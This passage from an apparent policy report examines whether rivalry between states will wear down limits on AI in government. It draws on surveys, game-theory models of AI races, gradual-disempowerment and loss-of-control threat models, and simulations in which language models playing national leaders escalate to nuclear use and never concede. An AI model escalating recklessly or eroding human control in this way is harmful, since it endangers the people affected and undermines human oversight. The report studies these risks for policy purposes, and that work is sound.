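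These differences matter for rivalry between states. If the figures are roughly right, most Americans would support their government in keeping AI out of political office, while China's government would face little popular resistance if it wanted to let AI in. But China's highest court has ruled out AI judges anyway, so public opinion is a poor guide to what the state will allow.

It is also unclear whether support will grow as younger people replace older ones. In Europe in 2021, more than 60% of people aged 25 to 34 liked the idea of algorithms in parliament and most people over 55 opposed it. SuperJob found the reverse in Russia, where 63% of people aged 45 and over favoured AI replacing officials, compared with 50% of people under 35.

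Experience with AI may reduce support too. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two Swiss surveys of about 1,500 people each, one conducted before the launch of ChatGPT and one after. Researchers asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make decisions such as approving a loan or releasing a prisoner. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%. None of the decisions was political, and the comparison cannot prove that chatbots caused the change, but it counts against the idea that people get used to AI making decisions.

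### Politicians and officials

Politicians write the limits, so their opinions matter more directly than the public's, but politicians are harder to survey. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) included public servants as well as citizens, though officials who carry out policy may not think like the politicians who make it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Most supported federal oversight of AI in areas such as data privacy and safety, and many felt unprepared to make decisions about AI. The survey covered AI in society, and policymakers who support rules for companies may not support rules for their own offices.

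Politicians' personal interests may differ from the public's. An algorithm that held a seat would take it from a politician, so politicians are likely to favour eligibility rules that exclude AI even where voters are divided. But a ban on AI advice would take away a tool that many of them find useful. They therefore have an interest in laws that keep AI out of office and allow it to advise, which is also roughly what the Global Dialogues participants wanted.

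### If a rival used AI

None of the survey questions described so far told people that a rival state was relying on AI. This is the most important gap in the survey evidence on whether limits would survive competitive pressure. To fill it, researchers could describe a law that requires a human to make certain military or diplomatic decisions, then tell a random half of respondents that a hostile government had dropped a similar law and was now acting faster. The difference in support between the two halves would measure the effect of the news about the rival.

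In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz reported two similar survey experiments with Americans on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents became significantly more supportive of developing these weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups might do so. The effect might be much weaker for most political decisions, because an AI finance minister, unlike a weapon, has no obvious use against a rival. The effect is more likely to apply to military command.

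European voters seem less moved by economic competition than by security threats. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 3,010 adults in ten countries. In it, 71% preferred to keep public spending on priorities such as education or healthcare rather than invest more in AI "to stay competitive". Asked for the most important goal for Europe's technological future, 42% chose security against geopolitical threats and 22% chose being competitive. A leader who wanted to drop a limit on AI would therefore probably do better to argue that it endangers national security than that it slows growth. Voters might still resist if the cost were visible, since 53% opposed higher defence spending if it meant cutting welfare.

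### From survey answers to laws

People often answer differently when a choice has consequences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that Matsuda won about 4,000 votes in Tama in 2018 while offering an AI mayor, but that when voters there were offered an AI mayor again in 2022, the option got only 516 votes. One local contest is weak evidence, and voters may have had other reasons to reject the candidate, but it shows that curiosity about AI in a survey need not become steady support at an election.

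Concern about AI may also have little effect on how people vote. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered US voters polled between February 28 and March 2, 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. A voter with that fear could still choose a candidate because of rent or healthcare. If few people change their vote over AI, legislators can ignore majority opinion or satisfy it with a symbolic law that is easy to pass, as with the votes to deny AI legal personhood.

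Many polls also do not ask who should decide. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 American adults surveyed in May 2026 thought government policy would probably not or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. These people might want strict limits but have little faith in the government to write or follow them. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans in October about a federal chatbot that answers questions about government services. Someone could trust it to find a passport form and still oppose using it in Cabinet decisions.

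Voters would also struggle to punish a government that ignored its own limits on AI, since they rarely see how ministers use AI advice. Hale (2026) reported in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* that the public wants to know more about how governments use AI. Without that knowledge, public opinion could help keep AI out of ministerial office but do very little to stop human ministers from leaving their decisions to AI in practice.

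## Why rivalry could make states drop their limits, and why it might not

A government could drop a limit that voters have supported for years because a foreign rival seems to be pulling ahead. The argument that this will happen is that AI will come to decide faster and better than humans, so states that refuse its help will lose ground to states that accept it, and will have to drop their limits or fall. If so, public support can delay the end of a limit but can't prevent it. However, several steps in the argument depend on facthat nobody has yet established.

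### How the pressure is supposed to work

Kulveit and colleagues warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that states serve citizens partly because citizens can vote, and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. This need may matter more than the votes, and it exists even in a dictatorship, which has to staff its police. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can listen less to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and most of its security from machines would be in a similar position.

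That would be bad for its citizens, but it might not weaken the state. A government that relies on machines could become both less accountable and more powerful, and its neighbours would have to respond to that power. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, called the end point of this process the "obsolescence regime". In it, humans who make decisions without AI can no longer compete. A company needs AI managers to survive in the market, and a country needs AI strategists to win a war. Humans might still hold every office, but their control would be nominal across the whole society, because they would fall behind their rivals if they ignored the AI's advice.

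To reach that point, six things would have to be true, and most of them need evidence:

1. AI makes some government decisions faster or better than officials do. Experiments can test this, at least for advice.
2. The limit stops the state from getting the benefit. A ban on AI ministers would not, if human ministers could still consult an AI adviser.
3. The benefit helps the state against its rivals and doesn't only improve services at home. The evidence would have to come from wars, negotiations or economic growth.
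4. The benefit is worth more than the state loses through AI's errors and its own weaker control.
5. Leaders notice the benefit and drop the limit, or else their state declines until it hardly matters.
6. Rivals cannot agree to keep the limit together. Past arms control agreements are the nearest evidence.

The argument that rivalry could make states drop their limits is strongest where speed matters. If an officer needs ten minutes to check an AI recommendation and a missile is eight minutes away, the missile will land before the officer can respond. If a Cabinet has six months to write a budget, requiring a human to approve it barely slows the state down. The quality of decisions is harder to compare than their speed, because a foreign ministry may get better advice from AI and still fail in a negotiation if the other side has more to offer.

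Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about companies, where it seems stronger. A firm that insists on close human oversight when its competitors don't may go bankrupt and disappear, but a state can default on its debts and still exist, and conquest has been rare since 1945. Competition therefore removes badly run states much more slowly than badly run firms. Much of the pressure on governments to drop limits probably comes from leaders' fear that a rival is gaining, whether or not it is. A limit could fall because of a faulty intelligence report, or survive for decades despite putting the state at a real disadvantage, because nobody in government had measured the disadvantage.

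Kulveit and colleagues recommend human oversight for critical decisions and limits on AI's autonomy in some areas, but they expect these to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value is lost by keeping a limit, the greater the incentive to get around it. Limits also work less well if only some countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least influence. The researchers' reasoning also suggests that companies which profit from selling AI to governments will have money to lobby against limits and can present their own interest as the nation's.

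The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, in which the only constraints are financial and physical. But these are races to develop AI, and a government could spend enormous sums on better models while still requiring a human judge to decide every criminal sentence.

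### A game between two states

A simple game, devised for this report with invented numbers, can illustrate when a rival's choice should matter. Two states each decide whether to keep a limit, such as a rule that a human must approve every military strike. If both keep it, each scores 0. If one drops it alone, it gains an advantage, *a*, but suffers harm, *r*, from relying on AI, so it scores *a* − *r*. The other state loses ground and scores −*l*. If both drop the limit, their advantages cancel out and each scores −*r*.

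The cost *r* includes mistaken strikes, and also the danger that an army of obedient machines helps a president cancel an election. With *a* = 5 and *l* = 6, the results depend on *r* as follows:

| Cost of relying on AI (*r*) | Score for dropping alone | Score for keeping alone | Score if both drop | Best choice if the rival keeps | Best choice if the rival drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | −6 | 1 | Drop | Drop |
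| 2 | 3 | −6 | −2 | Drop | Drop |
| 5.5 | −0.5 | −6 | −5.5 | Keep | Drop |
| 7 | −2 | −6 | −7 | Keep | Keep |

When *r* is 2, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping its limit whatever the other does. If its rival keeps the limit, a state scores 3 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. If its rival drops the limit, the state scores −2 by dropping its own and −6 by keeping it. Both therefore drop their limits and score −2, although each would have scored 0 if both had kept them.

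When *r* is 5.5, the two states face an assurance game. Dropping the limit alone now scores −0.5, so a state that expects its rival to keep the limit does better to keep it too. If the rival drops the limit, dropping it too scores −5.5, which is still better than the −6 for keeping it. It is therefore stable for both states to keep the limit or for both to drop it, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

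When *r* is 7, the limit holds without a treaty or inspectors, as long as each government understands its own interests. A state that drops the limit alone scores −2. If its rival has already dropped it, a state scores −6 by keeping the limit and −7 by dropping it too.

More reliable AI makes fewer mistakes, which lowers *r* and weakens limits. A limit that held unaided when *r* was 7 depends on trust at 5.5, and at 2 each state wants to escape it, though nobody has changed their mind about democracy. If *r* falls below zero, AI's benefits at home outweigh its risks, and keeping the limit only leaves a state worse off. At −1, both states score 1 after dropping it, so each would drop it even without a rival, and competition would not be to blame.

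Reliability doesn't lower every part of *r*, though. An AI soldier that follows orders perfectly will shoot fewer people by accident, but it will also obey an unlawful order more dependably than a human conscript. If a legislature keeps AI out of the police because it fears a coup, greater accuracy is no reason to relax the rule and may be a reason to tighten it.

Trust matters when *r* is between *a* and *l*, here between 5 and 6. This range is wider when states fear falling behind much more than they value being ahead. If *l* were 10, a limit with *r* = 7 would no longer hold unaided, since a state whose rival had dropped it would prefer −7 to −10. Within the range, a state should keep the limit if the probability that its rival will do so is at least (*l* − *r*)/(*l* − *a*). With *l* at 6, that threshold is 50% when *r* = 5.5 and 80% when *r* = 5.2, so a modest improvement in AI could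 lower *r* enough to break an agreement between two states whose trust in each other hadn't changed.

If the advantage of leading is bigger than the cost of falling behind, one state can end up AI-augmented while the other keeps its limit, and neither has a reason to change. With *a* = 6, *l* = 5 and *r* = 5.5, for example, each state wants to drop the limit only if the other keeps it. A restricting state might coexist with an AI-augmented rival for a long time. It would be poorer in some respects, but it would avoid the rival's mistakes.

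Real governments also choose more than once. Suppose the two states play the *r* = 2 game every year, and each keeps its limit until the other drops it. The first to drop its limit gains 3 that year and loses 2 every year afterwards, so it is 1 ahead after two years but 1 behind after three. A patient government might therefore keep its limit even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as its rival would promptly find out if it cheated. Cheating would be difficult to detect, though, if the rival had to check how carefully an official reads a file.

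The game may also understate the harm from dropping the limit. It applies *r* only to the state that drops the limit, but an AI error that starts a war hurts both sides. If dropping the limit also harmed the neighbour, the neighbour would suffer that harm whether or not it kept its own limit. The extra damage would make the result worse for both states without giving either a new reason to keep its limit, much as air pollution from abroad gives a country no reason to close its own factories.

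### What a race does to safety

In the two-state game a government either keeps a limit or drops it, whereas in practice it can check AI's work a little less each year. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this kind of gradual trade between safety and speed. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main variables:

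- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precautions the team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
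- The number of teams is *n*.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team scores 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or keep complete safety if that figure is above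 1.

With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They consider *µ* harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little reward.

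The paper also finds, more surprisingly, that information can make a race more dangerous. If the two teams are again bitter enemies, but *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. According to the paper's formulas, it rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42% if each also knows the other's.

A team that knows it is weak has an extra reason to take risks, compared with a team that doesn't know its own capability. In this example, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. Stronger teams take fewer risks, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

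When capabilities are public, disaster is more likely in close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Against a bitter enemy (*e* = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.9 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a leader with a gap of 0.1 has a 90% chance.

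There is an exception when hostility is moderate and skill matters little. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk falls from about 78% when each team knows only its own capability to 67% when everyone's capability is published. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was close to the real situation, since researchers didn't know how hard it would be to build AI. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, which must bring the race closer to the case where everybody can see who is just behind.

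#### From building AI to using it

A government that uses AI faces a similar trade-off between checking each recommendation carefully and acting sooner. Safety in the model then means the amount of real human review. A low *µ* describes work such as air defence, where a state can gain more by skipping review than by having better officers. In trade policy or diplomacy, a state's wealth and the skill of its negotiators probably matter much more than the hours saved, so under the model it would have little reason to stop checking. More rivals and greater hostility should make human control in name only more likely, so a state would have less reason to skip review when competing with an ally than with an enemy.

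Other parts of the model fit government poorly. In the model, the race to build AI ends when somebody wins, and a single disaster ruins everyone. Governments make thousands of decisions a day, most mistakes hurt mainly the country that makes them, and an agency can restore a check after a scandal. A cautious government can also watch a reckless one first. If a neighbour automates its benefits system and wrongly cuts off 20,000 families, officials elsewhere learn what *r* is without suffering the harm themselves. The model applies best to a military crisis, where a government may be unable to correct a mistake.

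The result about information should also be applied with care to the two-state game, because it concerns information about capability, while states in that game need to know whether a rival has kept its limit. A government might reasonably want to publish a rule that a human approves every strike, and prove that it follows the rule, while keeping secret how good its targeting software is. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build trust. The two kinds of information are also hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who watches officers review AI recommendations will learn a good deal about the AI.

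### Whether relying on AI makes a state stronger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give one of the bleaker accounts of competition between states. Because no world government protects states from each other, each looks after its own strength, mainly for security rather than to dominate. They expect AI to become a basis of economic and military power. A modern force without it would be outmatched, so governments would have to rely on automated defence. People would then lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, and would eventually lose the skills they need to take it back.

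They also argue that inventing a technology is not enough to gain an advantage from it. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. If AI follows this pattern, a state that builds the best models but forbids its own officers to use them could lose to one with slightly worse models and fewer rules. Germany still lost the war, however, so using a technology better does not guarantee victory.

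Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to make leaders accept dangers that they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task, might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. A 10% chance is over 30,000 times Compton's threshold. In the two-state game, these officials would know that *r* was high but drop the limit anyway because they thought *l* was higher.

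Even so, they would keep some limits. They warn that officers under time pressure may click "accept, accept, accept", and they think human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks. Requiring approval for those attacks could stop a "flash war", in which automated systems turn a small error into retaliation before anyone intervenes. They compare this to the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Their preferred state would use AI heavily, with forecasts for leaders at all levels, but would reserve a few decisions at the top for humans.

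#### Races that nobody wins

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept much of this picture of states and draw a different conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask why the United States would race to build superintelligence. The usual reason is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their survival. They argue that if both of these are true, racing is extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

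- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong motive to attack the project before it was finished.
- AI could give one side such an advantage only if it improved very quickly, and rapid improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country, so a race to protect democracy might end it.

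States in this position would be in a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table that gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which looks like a slip, since neither state would then have a reason to race. With those two figures swapped, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that trust, and the inspections that support it, could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

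An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how rivalry could lead a state to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it, even though it would much prefer that nobody did. Katzke and Futerman answer that the two countries can change these beliefs by checking on each other. That may be possible for a project that needs huge data centres, but it doesn't help a president who has to decide before any inspections take place.

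Most of this applies only partly to AI in government. A Cabinet that uses AI to write its budget doesn't threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent, so its neighbours won't attack to stop it, and fear of a shared catastrophe won't hold anyone back. Katzke and Futerman also concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look nearly the same and AI will be used throughout society. They have more hope for controlling superintelligence because they consider it an unusual case.

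Another part of their argument is more favorable to a state that limits AI. They point out that if AI improves military power gradually, other countries can develop their own systems and stay roughly level, so nobody gains a decisive advantage. Advances in office software and planning tools usually spread this way. A state that waited two years to let AI approve contracts would lose two years of savings, but it could then buy a better, more thoroughly tested system. In the game, *l* would be small, so even a modest *r* would be enough to keep the limit.

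Dependence on AI also gives an enemy something to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could sabotage a rival's AI project by poisoning its data or corrupting the model. They are writing about superintelligence projects, but an enemy could try the same methods against an AI system that advises generals. A country whose officers still practise making decisions could switch the system off and carry on. If they had lost those skills, they would have to either follow bad advice or manage without any. The state that restricts AI would see this benefit only in a war, and in peacetime it might look slow and expensive.

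#### Cheap prediction and human judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubt that better AI makes humans less important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they describe AI as a technology for prediction, or using data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgement about what matters and how much. When one input becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it usually becomes more valuable, as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. By making prediction cheaper, AI should therefore make good data and good judgement more valuable.

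A system might estimate a 70% chance that a lorry is carrying rockets and a 30% chance that it is carrying a family, but it cannot work out from the data how many civilian deaths a government should risk to destroy the rockets. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation to work where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics and maintenance. But a state that automated command and strategy would probably fight worse, because wars are rare and unlike each other, enemies try to deceive, and leaders disagree about what they are fighting for.

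If they are right, competition favours human judgement in the decisions that legislators most want to reserve for people. Such a limit would belong in the bottom row of the game's table, where a state keeps it whatever its rival does. The law would be somewhat redundant, since a sensible general would keep making those decisions without it, but it would still help stop a general from handing them to AI out of laziness or to avoid blame.

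Their argument is less secure than it was in 2022, before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. These models can set out a country's aims, weigh them against each other and recommend a strategy, which looks much more like judgement than estimating what is in a lorry does. A model might also predict what a particular president would decide, much as Hidalgo's digital twins would predict a citizen's vote. But predicting her choice doesn't give the model the authority to make it, and if she changes her mind about how many deaths are acceptable, the prediction is wrong. Experiments are needed to show how well AI does this kind of work, and the results may change with every new model.

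#### Autocrats with bad information

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could lead authoritarian leaders further into error, even though they have plenty of data about their citizens and few courts to stop them. Every government needs to find out when its policies are failing, and democracies learn this from elections, newspapers and protests. In an autocracy, people hide their complaints and officials report success, so an AI system trained on what they say and record will repeat their falsehoods. The leader may then trust these falsehoods more because they seem to come from an objective machine.

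Suppose a governor falsely reports a good harvest to please the capital, and newspapers repeat the claim. A model trained on these reports recommends exporting grain. If anybody complains about the shortage that follows, censors delete the complaint before it can be used to train the next version of the model. A human adviser could make the same mistake, but might hear about the shortage from a relative in the province.

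Shulman expects AI to do almost the opposite. He suggests that senior Chinese officials could have learned from honest AI advisers what was happening in Wuhan. Both views may be right, but about different systems. Satellites can count ships and measure crops without relying on a frightened official, so AI that used such data could bypass the governor. Satellites are much worse at showing whether soldiers will fight or whether the public believes the government. An autocrat would also have to want the truth, since one who punishes people for reporting bad news could easily order engineers to retrain a model that reported it.

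Farrell, Newman and Wallace think machine learning has also made political division worse in democracies, partly through social media, and divided citizens may agree on fewer facts. Their argument still weakens the claim that a democracy that restricts AI must lose to an autocracy that uses it, because the autocracy may be making worse decisions faster.

This would only partly reassure a democracy, because states act on what they believe, even when it is wrong. In the game with *a* = 5 and *l* = 6, suppose that relying on AI really takes 7 off a state's score, but an autocrat whose officials praise the system thinks it takes off only 2. He drops the limit and scores −2, when keeping it would have given him 0. His rival, which knows the true figure, keeps its limit and scores −6, so it suffers more from his mistake than he does. If AI actually makes his decisions worse, the advantage he gains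 should be smaller than 5 and the harm to his rival smaller than 6, unless those decisions include starting a war.

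## Experiments on AI in crisis decisions, forecasting and advice

A leader who overrates his AI system can hurt a rival as well as himself, so it matters how good these systems are. Experiments could replace the invented numbers in the two-state game with measurements of the advantage and harm of relying on AI. We know more about the harm so far, because several researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Others have compared AI with expert forecasters and debaters, or measured how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Very few have compared letting AI decide with letting a human decide with AI's advice, which is the choice a legislature would face.

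### Nuclear crises with AI leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 18 games against each other and three against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in all. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

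The 95% figure often quoted from this study is the share of games (20 out of 21) in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. It doesn't mean that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions, or that 95% of the games ended in all-out war. Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays, so the two are easy to confuse. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the game's random accidents raised it to the maximum. The table shows how often each model reached each level, including by accident.

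| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The rules penalized restraint because whichever side took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but victory did not depend on civilian deaths. Payne also described one of the leaders as having a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. The 95% is therefore poor evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president, but it is better evidence that these models did not treat nuclear weapons as off limits when using them helped to win.

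The models also never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even the minimal one, and even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. If two rivals relied on systems like these, each might expect the other to back down and be wrong most of the time.

The effect of deadlines may be the most worrying result for a government that wants to test an AI adviser before using it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. A defence ministry that had tested it only in exercises without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and then found it much more aggressive in an emergency. Payne could not be sure that the deadline alone caused the change, because there were few games and those with deadlines also used different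 scenarios.

### Repeating the question

Models chose nuclear options much less often when researchers asked them single questions and gave no reward for winning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

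Half of the scenarios were about escalation. In these, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, with both the lowest and highest shares coming from Chinese models. Most of these recommendations were to threaten nuclear force, not use it. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

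These percentages are shares of answers, while Payne's are shares of games, so the two can't be compared directly. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two leaders deciding each turn, which makes about 32 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 46% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. This is only an illustration, because real decisions in a crisis depend on each other. But it shows why a rate that looks low for one recommendation could be dangerous for a government that delegated decisions throughout a crisis.

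The answers were also unstable. Only the order of the options changed between runs, yet all five runs agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. A president could ask again if they disliked a recommendation, or ask only once and not know that the system might have answered differently. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data.

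Language can make an even bigger difference. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Each model was run 30 times in each of four languages on each of three versions of the situation, for a total of 3,240 runs. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 chose to launch in at least 83% of runs whatever the language or situation.

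Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win, so the launch rates can't be read as predictions. The differences between conditions are more useful, because the strategic situation stayed the same. Adding an instruction to write all analysis in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the question still in English, the rate was 37%. A ministry could easily add such an instruction for its staff's convenience and change the model's advice on nuclear war without noticing.

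### Comparisons with human players

To judge whether AI makes a state more reckless, researchers need to know what people would do in the same position. Payne, Jensen and Touchent had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 national-security experts with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

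The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but how aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers asked a model to write out the players' discussion or just to state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and changing the players' backgrounds did not produce the differences found among real people. A real Cabinet might include a former general who has seen a war and a finance minister worried about its cost, and a model that writes both parts may not reproduce their disagreement.

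An earlier simulation first drew attention to escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted this design to more realistic conflict zones and used it to measure legal and moral risks instead of escalation.

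Critics have answered that the tendency to escalate is fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with two simple interventions that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. This is a good reason not to treat aggression as a fixed property of language models. It is less comforting for a government, because a few sentences of instructions could presumably also make an AI adviser more warlike. Whoever writes those instructions would have a large influence on foreign policy without being subject to any eligibility rule.

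The experiments therefore support caution about delegating military decisions to AI, but they don't show that AI is generally more dangerous than human leaders. The only comparison with experts among them used models that are now long out of date, so newer models would need a new comparison.

### Forecasting and office work

Evidence of an advantage comes from less dramatic tasks, such as forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives people and AI systems the same questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

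In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better). That is roughly the difference between always giving the correct outcome a 72% chance and always giving it 68%. The institute estimated that AI would catch up in late 2026 if it kept improving at the same rate. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap may already have closed.

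Even if AI forecast much better than people, human-led government would not be at a disadvantage, because a minister can read an AI forecast before deciding. Forecasting tests also use questions that someone has already written and that have a clear answer by a certain date. A leader has to work out which questions matter, and often needs to know how a rival would respond to something nobody has tried.

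Trials with officials have mostly covered office work. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial and watched some staff do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no solid evidence that the time saved made it more productive. Assistants have improved a lot since 2024, but the trial shows why self-reported savings are weak evidence that a state has become more capable.

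Soldiers report a much larger gain from AI in choosing targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that 20 people using the US military's Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had needed more than 2,000. This was not a controlled trial. Sensors and communications had also improved since 2003, and the comparison doesn't measure how many targets were wrong. But if AI caused even a tenth of the reduction in staff, a rival without it would need far more people to keep up. Commanders still made the decisions, so a state could get this gain and keep human approval, provided that officers have time to look at what they approve.

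### People who check AI advice

The value of human approval depends on how often people catch a machine's mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received a suggestion, sometimes a wrong one, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

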